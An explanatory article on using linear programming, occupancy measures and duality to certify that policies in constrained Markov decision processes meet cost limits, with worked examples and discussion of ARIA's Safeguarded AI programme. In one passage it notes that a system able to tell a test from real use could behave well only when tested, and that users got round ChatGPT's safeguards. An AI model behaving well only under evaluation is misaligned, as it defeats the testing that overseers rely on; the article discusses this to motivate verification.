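# Linear programming and occupancy measures as a route to verifiable constraints in reinforcement learning

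## What is a constrained decision problem, and what would it mean to verify one?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. A constrained problem adds a cost and puts a limit on it. An operator may want a delivery robot to carry as many parcels as possible while keeping its expected number of collisions below a fixed figure. Linear programming, an optimization method from the 1940s, is one way to solve such problems and prove that a solution keeps to its limit. It applies directly when the problem has finitely many situations and actions and all the probabilities are known. The unknowns of the linear program are then visit counts, which are the average number of times the robot will take each action in each situation. Researchers call the full list of these counts an occupancy measure.

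### States, actions and limits

The standard model of such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which grew out of operations research in the 1950s. It has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities P(s′|s,a), which give the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the present state and action, not on how the process got there. Taking action a in state s earns an immediate reward r(s,a). A policy π is a rule for acting that gives a probability π(a|s) to each action available in each state. It may put all the probability on one action or spread it over several.

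Rewards arrive at every step and the process may run forever, so one needs a way of adding them up. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward that lies t steps ahead by γᵗ. The value function Vπ(s) is the expected discounted total that policy π collects from state s onward:

Vπ(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + γ r(s₁,a₁) + γ² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s.

After the first term, the rest of the sum is γ times the same sum started one step later. This gives one equation per state, in which the value now equals the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected value of the next state. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, show that for a finite model these equations have exactly one solution. The equations are linear, so anyone who has the model and the policy can compute Vπ by solving them, without running simulations.

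A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds one or more costs c(s,a) to an ordinary Markov decision process. Each cost accumulates as reward does, and its expected discounted total from the start may not exceed a limit d. The problem is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that respect every limit. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) uses this form. Belomestny and colleagues instead set lower limits on additional rewards, which is equivalent after a change of sign.

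### A machine that can break

A problem with two states illustrates most of the main ideas. A machine starts in the state "working", where its operator can run it fast or slow. In the state "broken", the only action is repair.

| State | Action | Reward | Cost | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| working | fast | 2 | 0 | working or broken, probability 0.5 each |
| working | slow | 1 | 0 | working |
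| broken | repair | 0 | 1 | working |

The discount factor is γ = 0.9 and the limit on expected discounted cost is d = 0.9.

If the operator always runs the machine slowly, the policy's value v satisfies v = 1 + 0.9v, so v = 10, and the policy incurs no cost. Always running fast earns more but exceeds the limit. The best permitted policy chooses between the two speeds at random.

The limit is looser than it may look, because it applies to the average over all possible runs. The earliest possible repair comes one step after the start and has a discounted cost of 0.9, the whole allowance, so a run with that repair and any later one exceeds 0.9. The constraint permits such runs as long as others with fewer or later repairs bring the average back within the limit. Discounting also loosens the limit, since a repair forty steps from now counts for only about 0.015 of a repair today.

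### Linear programs and the proofs that come with them

A linear program asks for the largest (or smallest) value of a weighted sum, subject to linear equations and inequalities. Take two unknowns x and y, neither of them negative:

maximize 2x + y, subject to x + y ≤ 4 and x ≤ 3.

The point x = 3, y = 1 meets both conditions and gives 7. Adding the two inequalities shows that 2x + y ≤ 7 at every permitted point, so 7 is the best possible value. Testing points one by one could not prove this, because there are infinitely many of them. The proof consists of two numbers, a weight of 1 on each inequality.

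Other weights give weaker bounds. Doubling the first inequality and ignoring the second gives 2x + 2y ≤ 8, and since y is not negative, 2x + y ≤ 8. This bound is sound (never wrong) but not tight, because the true maximum is 7. Finding the weights that give the lowest upper bound is itself a linear program, called the dual of the original, or primal, program. Weak duality is the fact that any admissible weights give an upper bound on the value of every permitted point. Strong duality is the fact that if the primal has a best value, some choice of weights gives a bound exactly equal to it.

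Weights can also prove that a set of linear constraints has no solution. Suppose we add the constraint 2x + y ≥ 8. The two unit weights still give 2x + y ≤ 7, and combining these inequalities gives 8 ≤ 7, a contradiction. By Farkas' lemma, a system of linear inequalities either has a solution or has weights that combine the inequalities into a contradiction, but never both. Either one is a short proof that anyone can check, by substituting the solution into the inequalities or by using the weights to add them up.

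An MDP's policies, values and limits all fit into this form. Belomestny and colleagues note that if the numbers in the model are rational, linear programming finds an optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the model's description.

### Three meanings of "satisfying a constraint"

Papers on safe reinforcement learning often report that a method satisfies its constraint. That can mean a low measured cost, a theorem about the algorithm, or a proof about a specific policy, which are very different claims.

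Experimental papers usually call a policy safe if its measured cost is low. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (2026) follows a benchmark that counts a policy as safe if its average cost per test episode stays within the limit, which is 10 on one group of tasks and 5 on the others. Each result is an average over three training runs with 20 test episodes each. A policy whose cost is 0 in 99% of episodes and 1,000 in the other 1% has an expected cost of 10, twice the stricter limit, yet all 60 test episodes would have zero cost about 55% of the time. The three training runs also produce three different policies, and their average cost can be within the limit even if one of them exceeds it.

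More episodes would fix the sampling error, but the average would still not show how bad the worst episodes are. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measure the average cost of the worst 10% of episodes to find policies that respect the limit on average but break it badly when things go wrong. Even a proof that a policy respects the limit on average would not rule this out, so such cases need a different constraint.

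In theoretical papers, verification instead means proving a convergence theorem about an algorithm. Many of these algorithms alternate between improving the policy and adjusting a penalty on cost, and the theorem bounds how far the result can be from the best permitted policy after a given number of rounds. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) observe in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that existing guarantees typically hold for a mixture of the policies from all rounds, whereas in practice people deploy the last one. Deploying the mixture means drawing one policy at random. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (2026) points out that the constraint then holds only in expectation over the draw. For example, a training run on the machine might swing between "always slow" and "always fast". If slow comes up often enough, the mixture is within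 the limit, but an operator who draws "always fast" has a policy that exceeds it.

Researchers have been closing this gap. Lu and colleagues prove that the final policy converges, including for a simple parametric family of policies. *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs* (Tran, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proves this for agents that learn while they explore. These are the right kind of theorem for deployment, but they describe an idealized algorithm under stated assumptions. Applying them to a particular saved policy also requires trusting the code, the settings and the length of the run that produced it, since a bug can produce a policy that exceeds its limit even though the theorem is true.

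A certificate, by contrast, applies to a single policy. It consists of data that a simple program can use to confirm that the policy's expected cost in the given model is at most d. The check is the same whether the policy came from a correct algorithm, a buggy one or a guess.

### The parts of a verification claim

Verifying a policy requires five things. The model lists the states, actions, transition probabilities, costs, discount factor and starting state. The property is the statement to be verified, which in the example is that the expected discounted cost from "working" is at most 0.9. The policy is a specific table of probabilities. The certificate plays the role of the two weights in the small linear program. The checker is a program that reads the other four and accepts or rejects.

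The British research funder ARIA (the Advanced Research and Invention Agency) uses nearly the same list. Its *Funded projects* describes proof certificates as efficiently checkable arguments that a controller, combined with a world model, satisfies its specification. This arrangement is meant to keep the trusted part small. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the current thesis of ARIA's programme on the subject, Ammann assigns the difficult search to AI systems, which nobody has to trust, and relies on a small trusted checker.

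Other parts of the system must still be trusted. The deployed policy must be the one the checker read, and Ammann lists this matching of proof to system among the open problems. More importantly, the proof is about the model. If the fast setting really breaks the machine with probability 0.6 rather than 0.5, a certificate for the table above is still valid, but the real machine may exceed its limit. In most reinforcement learning, the true probabilities are unknown. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the usual aim of keeping the expected cost below the threshold under the true, unknown dynamics. No checker can take those dynamics as input, so a certificate can cover them only through an argument that connects the model to the world.

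### Why safety researchers want such proofs

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes the broadest case for proofs of this kind, starting from the weakness of testing. Testers who try to provoke bad behavior can fail to find it. ChatGPT went through months of detailed evaluation, but users got around its safeguards within a day of release. A million miles of driving without an intervention is decent evidence of a low failure rate, but only while the roads stay the same. If other drivers become more aggressive around autonomous cars, the estimate may no longer hold. A system that can tell a test from real use could also behave well only in the test.

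Their alternative has three components. A world model describes how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues grade verifiers from 0 to 10. Levels 1 to 5 are increasingly thorough tests. At level 6, the testing would cover every possible input if it ran forever, and at level 8 one also knows how much a finite run has left uncovered. Level 9 is a sound bound on the probability of failure, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read and check. They regard only the top three levels as strong. Linear programming certificates for a small, known model are comparable to these, although they bound an expected cost rather than a probability of failure.

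The world model has a separate scale and presents most of the difficulty. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a guarantee over n steps holds in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at one in a thousand and a thousand steps, that is about 37%. They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model well enough by arguing that every approach to safety rests on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is true, but an explicit assumption can still be false. They add that an AI able to carry out complicated plans reliably would show that accurate models are possible. This second reply seems weaker, since a model inside a capable system might not be one that people can audit or a checker can use.

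*(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "That reply is weaker than the first, since a model buried in a capable system need not be one that people can audit or a checker can use.")*

The idea has some official support. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a topic, and David Dalrymple launched Safeguarded AI at ARIA to put it into practice. The programme's original aim, in early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful systems should be deployed only through verifying "gatekeepers". In November 2025 ARIA (2025) explained that it had dropped the strand that would have developed specialized machine learning for this purpose because Dalrymple now expected ordinary frontier models to acquire many of the necessary abilities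 anyway. In a May 2026 thesis, Ammann moves the £18 million set aside for that work to tools for modeling and proof, and concedes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely.

According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the £59 million programme is directed by Nora Ammann, with Dalrymple as technical advisor, and is due to end in late 2027. It has cancelled a planned second round of projects on cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment, and is putting £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects. The tools may well carry over to constrained decision problems, but the main demonstrations will now concern software and hardware security rather than controllers that act under uncertainty.

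The programme depends on AI making proofs easy to find. So far they have taken a lot of work. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) puts the effort of verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. In a finite, known CMDP, finding the proof already takes little effort, because the solver finds the best policy and the weights that prove it best in the same run.

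## How does an occupancy measure turn the problem into a linear program?

The linear program such a solver uses dates from 1960. Kallenberg (1983), in *Linear Programming and Finite Markovian Control Problems*, credits it to d'Epenoux, who treated discounted rewards, and to Manne and De Ghellinck, who treated long-run averages. Derman's 1970 textbook covered problems with added constraints, and in 1983 Kallenberg still knew of no technique other than linear programming for solving them. Altman (1998), in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, derived the dual program for models with countably many states. His book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021), first published in 1999, is now the standard reference. All of this work replaces the policy's probabilities with visit counts as the unknowns, which makes both the reward and the limits linear.

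### Counting visits

The occupancy measure of a policy π is

x(s,a) = Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a), summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

Discounted counts are easier to picture if we treat the discount as a chance of stopping. Suppose the machine's run ends with probability 0.1 after each step. It then reaches step t with probability 0.9ᵗ, so x(s,a) is the ordinary expected number of times the operator takes action a in state s before the run ends. Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, note that this reading makes discounted models a special case of models that stop at a random time.

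Not every table of nonnegative numbers is an occupancy measure, because each visit to a state needs an arrival. Let ρ(s) be the probability that the process starts in s. Step 0 then contributes ρ(s) to the visits to s. At any later step the process can be in s only if it was in some state s′ one step earlier, took some action a′ there, and moved to s, which happens with probability P(s|s′,a′). The later visit carries one more factor of γ than the earlier one. Adding up over all steps gives

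Σₐ x(s,a) = ρ(s) + γ Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′), for every state s,

where the sum on the right runs over all s′ and a′. These are the flow constraints, one linear equation per state. Adding them all together shows that the total T of the entries satisfies T = 1 + γT, so T = 1/(1−γ), which is 10 for the machine.

Some papers multiply x by 1−γ so that the entries sum to 1. The lecture notes *Linear programming formulation* define the occupancy measure this way, but their flow equations lack the matching factor of 1−γ on ρ(s), so the definition and the equations give different totals.

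The machine starts in "working", and its two flow constraints are

x(fast) + x(slow) = 1 + 0.9 [0.5 x(fast) + x(slow) + x(repair)]

x(repair) = 0.45 x(fast).

The second equation has no starting term because the machine never starts broken. Each use of the fast setting leads to a repair one step later with probability 0.5, and 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

### From counts back to a policy

The derivation shows that every policy has an x that satisfies the flow constraints. This includes policies with memory, because no step assumed that the action depends only on the current state. The converse must also hold, or the linear program's solution might be a table of numbers that no policy can produce.

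Take any nonnegative x that satisfies the flow constraints, and write m(s) for the state total Σₐ x(s,a). Define a policy by

π(a|s) = x(s,a) / m(s)

wherever m(s) is positive, with any probabilities at all in the remaining states. Then x(s,a) = m(s) π(a|s) everywhere, and substituting this into the flow constraints gives

m(s) = ρ(s) + γ Σ m(s′) Pπ(s|s′),

where Pπ(s|s′) is the probability that π moves the process from s′ to s. The true state counts of π satisfy the same equations. Let e(s) be the difference between m(s) and the true count. The starting terms cancel, which leaves e(s) = γ Σ e(s′) Pπ(s|s′). Taking absolute values and adding over all states gives Σ|e(s)| ≤ γ Σ|e(s)|, because the probabilities of leaving any state sum to 1. With γ below 1 this forces e to be zero everywhere. So m holds the true state counts of π, and x is its occupancy measure. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy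 Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) puts the result in one line: the flow constraints are necessary and sufficient.

Even if a policy consults its entire past, the formula above extracts from its x a memoryless policy with the same expected reward and cost. This also works for the mixtures of policies from different training rounds that many convergence theorems describe. Suppose an operator draws "always fast" with probability 0.29 and "always slow" otherwise. The average counts are x(fast) = 2, x(slow) = 7.1 and x(repair) = 0.9. The extracted policy runs fast with probability 2/9.1, about 0.22, at each working step, and its expected cost is 0.9, the same as the mixture's. The operator can therefore meet the limit with this single policy instead of drawing one at random.

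### Why the cost becomes linear

Every visit to (s,a) adds c(s,a) to the cost, so the expected discounted cost is Σ c(s,a) x(s,a). The expected discounted reward has the same form, so both are weighted sums of the unknowns x(s,a), with weights given by the model.

Expected reward and cost are much harder to work with as functions of the policy than as functions of the occupancy measure, because the probability of reaching a state depends on what the policy does in earlier states. Suppose a robot takes the stairs with probability p and the lift otherwise, and once on the stairs it runs with probability q. Running has a cost of 1, every other action has a cost of 0, and the trip then ends. With γ = 0.9, the expected cost is 0.9pq. The policy p = 1, q = 0 always takes the stairs and walks, while the policy p = 0, q = 1 never takes the stairs but would run if it did. Both have an expected cost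 of 0, but the policy halfway between them, p = q = 0.5, has an expected cost of 0.225. If the limit is 0.1, the first two policies are permitted and the halfway policy is not, so the permitted set is not convex, and a method that improves a policy by small steps has no general guarantee of finding the best one.

Averaging the two policies' visit counts instead gives a cost of zero, because the average reaches the stairs in half the episodes and never runs on them. The policy extracted from these counts has p = 0.5 and q = 0. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) moves to occupancy measures because value is a nonlinear function of the policy.

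The constrained problem is now the linear program

maximize Σ r(s,a) x(s,a)

subject to the flow constraints, Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ d, and x(s,a) ≥ 0 for all s and a.

The linear program has one unknown per state-action pair, one equation per state and one inequality per limit. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) gives the version for problems that end after a fixed number of steps H. This version has a separate set of unknowns for each step, so it has H times as many, and the extracted policy can act differently at different steps.

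The machine's program is small enough to solve by hand. The three counts sum to 10 and x(repair) = 0.45 x(fast), so x(slow) = 10 − 1.45 x(fast). The reward 2 x(fast) + x(slow) is then 10 + 0.55 x(fast). The reward increases with x(fast), but the cost 0.45 x(fast) may not exceed 0.9, so the optimum is x(fast) = 2.

| Policy | x(fast) | x(slow) | x(repair), equal to the cost | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
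| always slow | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| best within the limit | 2 | 7.1 | 0.9 | 11.1 |
| always fast (best without a limit) | 6.90 | 0 | 3.10 | 13.79 |

### The dual program and its prices

As before, the dual puts a weight on each constraint. Each flow constraint gets a weight V(s), which may have either sign because the constraint is an equation, and the cost limit gets a weight λ ≥ 0, its multiplier. Suppose that for every state and action

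V(s) ≥ r(s,a) − λ c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Multiply each of these inequalities by x(s,a) and add them all up. The flow constraints reduce the terms in V to Σ ρ(s) V(s), which leaves

Σ r(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ Σ ρ(s) V(s) + λ Σ c(s,a) x(s,a) ≤ Σ ρ(s) V(s) + λd.

The last step holds because x respects the limit. So any V and λ that satisfy the inequalities give an upper bound on the reward of every permitted policy. The dual program looks for the lowest such bound:

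minimize Σ ρ(s) V(s) + λd, subject to the inequalities above and λ ≥ 0.

(*Linear programming formulation* uses the names the other way round, so its primal is the program over value functions.)

The inequalities look like the equations for a value function, with λc subtracted from the reward. Here λ is a penalty per unit of cost, and V(s) is at least the best value obtainable from s under that penalty. With no cost limit and no penalty, the smallest V that satisfies the inequalities is the optimal value function. Kallenberg derives the linear programming method from this fact, and calls the vectors that satisfy the inequalities in this case superharmonic.

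For the machine the dual is to minimize V(working) + 0.9λ subject to

- slow: V(working) ≥ 1 + 0.9 V(working)
- fast: V(working) ≥ 2 + 0.45 V(working) + 0.45 V(broken)
- repair: V(broken) ≥ −λ + 0.9 V(working).

The inequality for "slow" requires V(working) to be at least 10. If V(working) is exactly 10 and the other two inequalities hold with equality, then V(broken) = 3.5/0.45, about 7.78, and λ = 9 − V(broken) = 11/9. The bound is then 10 + 0.9 × 11/9 = 11.1. A permitted policy earns exactly 11.1, so both solutions are optimal.

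The two programs always agree like this if at least one policy meets the limits. The primal then has an optimal solution, because its entries are nonnegative and sum to 1/(1−γ), so strong duality for linear programs guarantees that the dual has the same optimal value. This holds even though the problem is nonconvex in the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes the optimal multiplier as a shadow price, the gain in the best achievable reward per unit that the limit is loosened. Raising the machine's limit from 0.9 to 1 would add about 0.12 to the reward. The multiplier stays at 11/9 until the limit reaches 3.10. At that point "always fast" is permitted, and loosening the limit further does not increase the reward.

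### Complementary slackness

When the two programs have the same optimal value, both inequalities in the chain above hold with equality at optimal solutions. This gives two conditions, known as complementary slackness. If x(s,a) is positive, the dual inequality for (s,a) holds with equality. If λ is positive, the policy uses its whole cost allowance. Conversely, a permitted x and an admissible pair V, λ that meet both conditions are optimal, because the bound then equals the reward.

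The conditions also show which actions an optimal policy will never take. Suppose the manufacturer adds a turbo setting that earns 2.5 and breaks the machine with probability 0.8. Without the limit, always using turbo would be best, with a reward of 14.53. Under the limit, the right-hand side of turbo's dual inequality is 2.5 + 0.9 (0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 7.78) = 9.9. That is below V(working) = 10, so the old dual solution is still admissible and 11.1 is still the best reward, without solving the program again. The difference of 0.1 is how much reward each discounted use of turbo would lose.

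Replacing the limit with a penalty of λ per unit of cost gives an ordinary Markov decision process, but its optimal policies can violate the limit. In the machine example, λ is 11/9, so a policy's value under the penalty is 10 + 0.55 x(fast) − (11/9) × 0.45 x(fast), which is 10 whatever x(fast) is. Every policy is therefore optimal for the penalized problem, including "always fast", which exceeds the limit more than threefold. *A Primal-Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2021) makes the general point that a policy that is optimal under the optimal multiplier need not solve the original problem. Algorithms that search for λ and the policy together by gradient steps also have to deal with these ties between policies.

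### Why the best policy may have to randomize

An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that takes one fixed action in each state. The machine has only two such policies. The permitted one earns 10, and randomizing raises this to 11.1.

The number of cost limits bounds how much a policy needs to randomize. If a linear program has a solution, it has one at a corner of the permitted region, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of equations. (Kallenberg states this in terms of linearly independent columns.) With no cost limit, there is one equation per state. Every state the process visits needs at least one action with a positive count, so at a corner each has exactly one and the policy is deterministic. Each cost limit adds one equation, along with an unknown for any unused allowance. K limits therefore allow at most K extra actions across the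 whole model. The machine has two states and one limit, so at most three counts can be positive, and its solution uses all three.

Piunovskiy and Zhang prove a related result for general state spaces and undiscounted, nonnegative costs. Under mild conditions, a problem with J constraints has a solution that is a mixture of at most J + 1 occupancy measures from deterministic policies. In the machine example, this mixture is the random draw between "always fast" and "always slow" with probabilities 0.29 and 0.71.

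An operator can often use memory instead of choosing a machine's speed at random. Running fast for the first two working steps and slowly after that costs 0.835 and earns 11.02, which is almost optimal. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* studies policies that combine randomization with changes over time. It finds that, with M constraints, there are optimal policies in which randomization adds at most M actions and changes over time add at most M more. These policies make a bounded number of random choices in any one run, whereas a memoryless randomized policy may keep randomizing forever.

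### Dependence on the starting state

In an ordinary Markov decision process, the best action in each state does not depend on where the process started. This no longer holds under a limit on total cost, because the limit applies to all states together, and how much cost is allowed in one state depends on how likely the process is to reach it. Efroni and colleagues point out that Bellman's principle of optimality can then fail, which rules out the usual method of working backward and choosing the best action state by state.

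Suppose the machine starts broken with probability 0.45, so that initial repairs use half the allowance. The linear program now gives x(fast) = 1 and x(slow) = 8.1, so the best policy runs fast with probability 0.11 instead of 0.22 and earns 10.1. The earlier policy would now have an expected cost of 1.31. If the machine always starts broken, no policy meets the limit because the first repair already has a cost of 1.

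In *Initial Distribution Sensitivity of Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Tercan and Ozay (2025) bound the optimal value for a new starting distribution without solving the problem again. Their best bound comes from the dual. The starting distribution appears in the dual's objective but not in its inequalities, so V and λ from one start remain feasible for every other, and Σ ρ(s) V(s) + λd is a valid upper bound for any ρ. For the machine that starts broken with probability 0.45, the old dual solution gives 0.55 × 10 + 0.45 × 7.78 + 1.1 = 10.1, which is the exact optimal value. But because this is only an upper bound, it can be finite even when no policy satisfies the constraint, as with the machine that always starts broken, where it gives 8.88.

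On 100 randomly generated problems, each with 100 states and two constraints, the median gap between the dual bound and the true optimum was 0.014% of the true value for starting distributions fairly close to the original uniform one and 0.297% for the most distant ones. Perturbation theory gave an upper bound that was off by 2% to 9%, but it also gives a lower bound, which the dual does not. The dual bound was even tighter on a more structured task, with a median gap of at most 0.004%. This result is a useful check because random problems may be unusually easy, since averaging over many random transitions tends to make states resemble one another.

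That task was to balance a pendulum that hangs partly in water, with limits on time under water and on the energy of the applied torque. Tercan and Ozay divided its positions and speeds into 2,500 states. They solved the problem for three starting distributions and tested each policy on 100 random others, counting how often it met both limits and came within 0.01 of the best achievable reward. The policy for a uniform start passed in 51% of cases, the policy for a start near the top in 33%, and the policy for a start at the bottom in 1%. Computing these figures by solving the problem again for each test distribution took about 16 minutes. The dual bound took 0.03 seconds and gave conservative estimates of 51%, 26% and 1%.

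The policy for a start near the top broke the energy limit from most other starts, a failure that matters for safety. A pendulum that begins upright needs little torque and rarely reaches other positions, so the policy could apply a great deal of torque in those positions with almost no effect on expected energy use. A constraint on expected totals has little influence on behavior in states that the process seldom visits, and none in states with a count of zero, where the extraction formula allows any action. Following the solution for the actual starting state would avoid the problem, but requires one linear program per starting state.

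### Long-run averages

Some applications have no natural discount factor. A factory may care about the fraction of time that a machine spends broken over many years. The natural x(s,a) is then the long-run fraction of steps on which the operator takes action a in state s. The entries sum to 1, and the flow constraints lose both the discount and the starting term:

Σₐ x(s,a) = Σ P(s|s′,a′) x(s′,a′), for every state s.

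For the machine, this gives x(repair) = 0.5 x(fast). If repairs may take up at most a tenth of all steps, the best solution is x(fast) = 0.2, x(slow) = 0.7 and x(repair) = 0.1, with an average reward of 1.1 per step. Without the limit, "always fast" would give an average of 4/3.

The method works here because the machine is unichain: under each deterministic policy, there is a single group of states that the process keeps revisiting, wherever it starts. *Randomized and past-dependent policies for Markov decision processes with multiple constraints* (1989) makes the same assumption when it bounds how much randomization K average-cost limits require. Deciding whether a model is unichain is NP-complete, so the assumption can be hard to check for a large model.

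Without that assumption, extracting a policy from the solution can fail. Yu, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, give an example with two states, where the process can stay in its current state or move to the other. Staying in state 2 earns a reward of 1, and the constraint requires the process to spend at least half of all steps staying in state 1. The linear program's solution spends half of all steps staying in state 1 and half staying in state 2, for a reward of 0.5. This satisfies the flow constraints because the process never moves between states. But the extracted policy always stays in the state where it starts. If it starts in state 1, it earns nothing, and if it starts in state 2, it violates the constraint by never visiting state 1.

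A memoryless policy that occasionally moves between the states can earn almost 0.5. If it leaves state 1 with a small probability ε and state 2 with a slightly larger one, ε/(1−2ε), it meets the constraint exactly and earns 0.5 − ε/(1−ε), which is about 0.49 when ε = 0.01. The reward approaches 0.5 as ε shrinks, but at ε = 0 the policy never leaves its starting state, so no memoryless policy is optimal. A policy with memory can reach 0.5 by alternating between the states in longer and longer stretches.

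The example is weakly communicating, which is a looser condition than unichain. It means that some policy links all the states, except those that the process eventually leaves for good under every policy. Yu and colleagues proved in May 2026 that strong duality still holds among memoryless policies for finite models of this kind, provided that some such policy meets the constraint. In these models the achievable occupancy measures no longer fill the whole region defined by the flow constraints and may not even form a convex set, but the proof shows that only some boundary points are missing. Every interior point is achievable, so policies can get arbitrarily close to the linear program's best value. Every corner is also achievable, and for a fixed multiplier the best value over the region is always reached at a corner, so the missing points do not change the dual either.

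The theorem shows that the upper bound still holds, but it does not justify the extraction step. In the discounted case, if a table x satisfies the constraints, so does the policy extracted from it. A weakly communicating average-reward model lacks this guarantee, so verifying a policy requires computing its long-run cost from its actual starting state.

Multichain models, the most general class, may have no policy that links the states, and Yu and colleagues leave open whether strong duality over memoryless policies extends to them. Kallenberg's earlier linear program for the general case leads to an optimal policy whose action probabilities depend on both the current state and the time, since an optimal policy that ignores the time need not exist.

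## What exactly can be certified in a finite, known model?

A solver for the two linear programs returns visit counts, values and a multiplier. A checker can use such numbers to confirm four claims, each with its own set of inequalities.

| Claim | Certificate | What the checker tests |
|---|---|---|
| This policy meets the limit | a number u(s) for each state | in every state, u is at least the policy's immediate cost plus γ times its expected next u; the average of u over starting states is at most d |
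| Some policy meets all the limits | visit counts x(s,a) | x is nonnegative, satisfies the flow constraints and respects every limit |
| No policy meets all the limits | a weight on each limit and a number W(s) for each state | for every action, W is at most the weighted cost plus γ times the expected next W; the average of W over starting states exceeds the weighted limits |
| This policy is within ε of the best | bounds on the policy's reward and cost, and a dual solution V, λ | the cost bound is within the limit; the dual's upper bound exceeds the reward bound by at most ε |

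The tests need only addition, multiplication and comparison.

### A supersolution bounds a policy's cost

Let cπ(s) be the expected immediate cost of policy π in state s. A supersolution for π is a function u with

u(s) ≥ cπ(s) + γ Σ Pπ(s′|s) u(s′), for every state s.

Then u(s) is at least the policy's expected discounted cost from s. To prove it, apply the inequality again to each u(s′) on the right. Probabilities are never negative, so this can only lower the right-hand side, and the inequality still holds. After n such substitutions,

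u(s) ≥ (expected discounted cost of the first n steps) + γⁿ E[u(sₙ)].

A finite model has a largest and a smallest u, so the last term shrinks to zero as n grows, leaving the full expected cost.

The machine's best permitted policy runs fast with probability 20/91 at each working step, and so breaks the machine with probability 10/91. Its certificate is u(working) = 0.9 and u(broken) = 1.81. The checker computes two right-hand sides:

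- working: 0.9 × (10/91 × 1.81 + 81/91 × 0.9) = 0.9
- broken: 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81.

Both equal the corresponding u, and u(working) equals the limit, so the policy passes. If the operator rounds 20/91 to 0.22, the policy's expected cost rises to 0.9008, and no valid certificate can give the cost as 0.9.

Every policy that meets its limit has a certificate of this kind, because its own cost function satisfies the inequalities with equality. The checker could find that function by solving the equations. This is easy for two states, but for a million it takes much more work than substitution. A supersolution need not equal the cost function. With the same policy, u(working) = 1 and u(broken) = 2 pass the test and prove a cost of at most 1. But raising a single entry can invalidate a certificate. If u(broken) goes from 1.81 to 2 while u(working) stays at 0.9, the test fails because the right-hand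 side for "working" becomes 0.919, which exceeds 0.9.

A single supersolution bounds the cost from every starting state. When the machine starts broken with probability 0.45, averaging the same two numbers, weighted by the starting probabilities, gives the cost of 1.31 found earlier.

### Repairing a bound that fails the test

Suppose that u fails the test, but by at most ε in any state:

u(s) ≥ cπ(s) + γ Σ Pπ(s′|s) u(s′) − ε, for every state s.

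Adding the same constant k to every entry of u raises the left-hand side by k but the right-hand side by only γk, because the probabilities sum to 1. The shortfall therefore shrinks by (1−γ)k, and k = ε/(1−γ) removes it. The resulting function is a supersolution, so the policy's cost from s is at most u(s) + ε/(1−γ).

*Feature Selection Using Regularization in Approximate Linear Programs for Markov Decision Processes* (2010) states the same bound for optimal values as a standard fact. *Global Optimization for Value Function Approximation* (2010) applies the shift to a single policy to make an approximate value function satisfy the inequality.

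The checker can measure ε itself, so any function u gives a sound bound, whether it came from a linear program, a simulation, a neural network or a weighted sum of basis functions. The bound may still be too loose to be useful. If u is zero everywhere, the machine's test fails by 1 in the state "broken", and the repaired bound is 1/(1−0.9) = 10, although no policy for the machine costs more than about 3.10.

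Small errors can also matter. Rounding u(broken) from 1.81 to 1.8 makes the test fail by 0.01. The repair adds 0.1 to both entries, and the new bound of 1.0 no longer proves that the policy meets its limit. With γ = 0.99, repairing the same error would add 1 to each entry.

### Whether any policy meets the limits

Visit counts are enough to prove that some policy meets the limits. For the machine, these counts are x(fast) = 2, x(slow) = 7.1 and x(repair) = 0.9. The checker confirms that 2 + 7.1 = 1 + 0.9 × (0.5 × 2 + 7.1 + 0.9), that 0.9 = 0.45 × 2, and that the cost of 0.9 is within the limit. Dividing each count by its state's total then gives a policy that meets the limit.

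Proving that no policy meets the limits takes a different argument, since nobody can try every policy. Choose a weight zᵢ ≥ 0 for each limit dᵢ, and a function W with

W(s) ≤ Σᵢ zᵢ cᵢ(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) W(s′), for every state and action.

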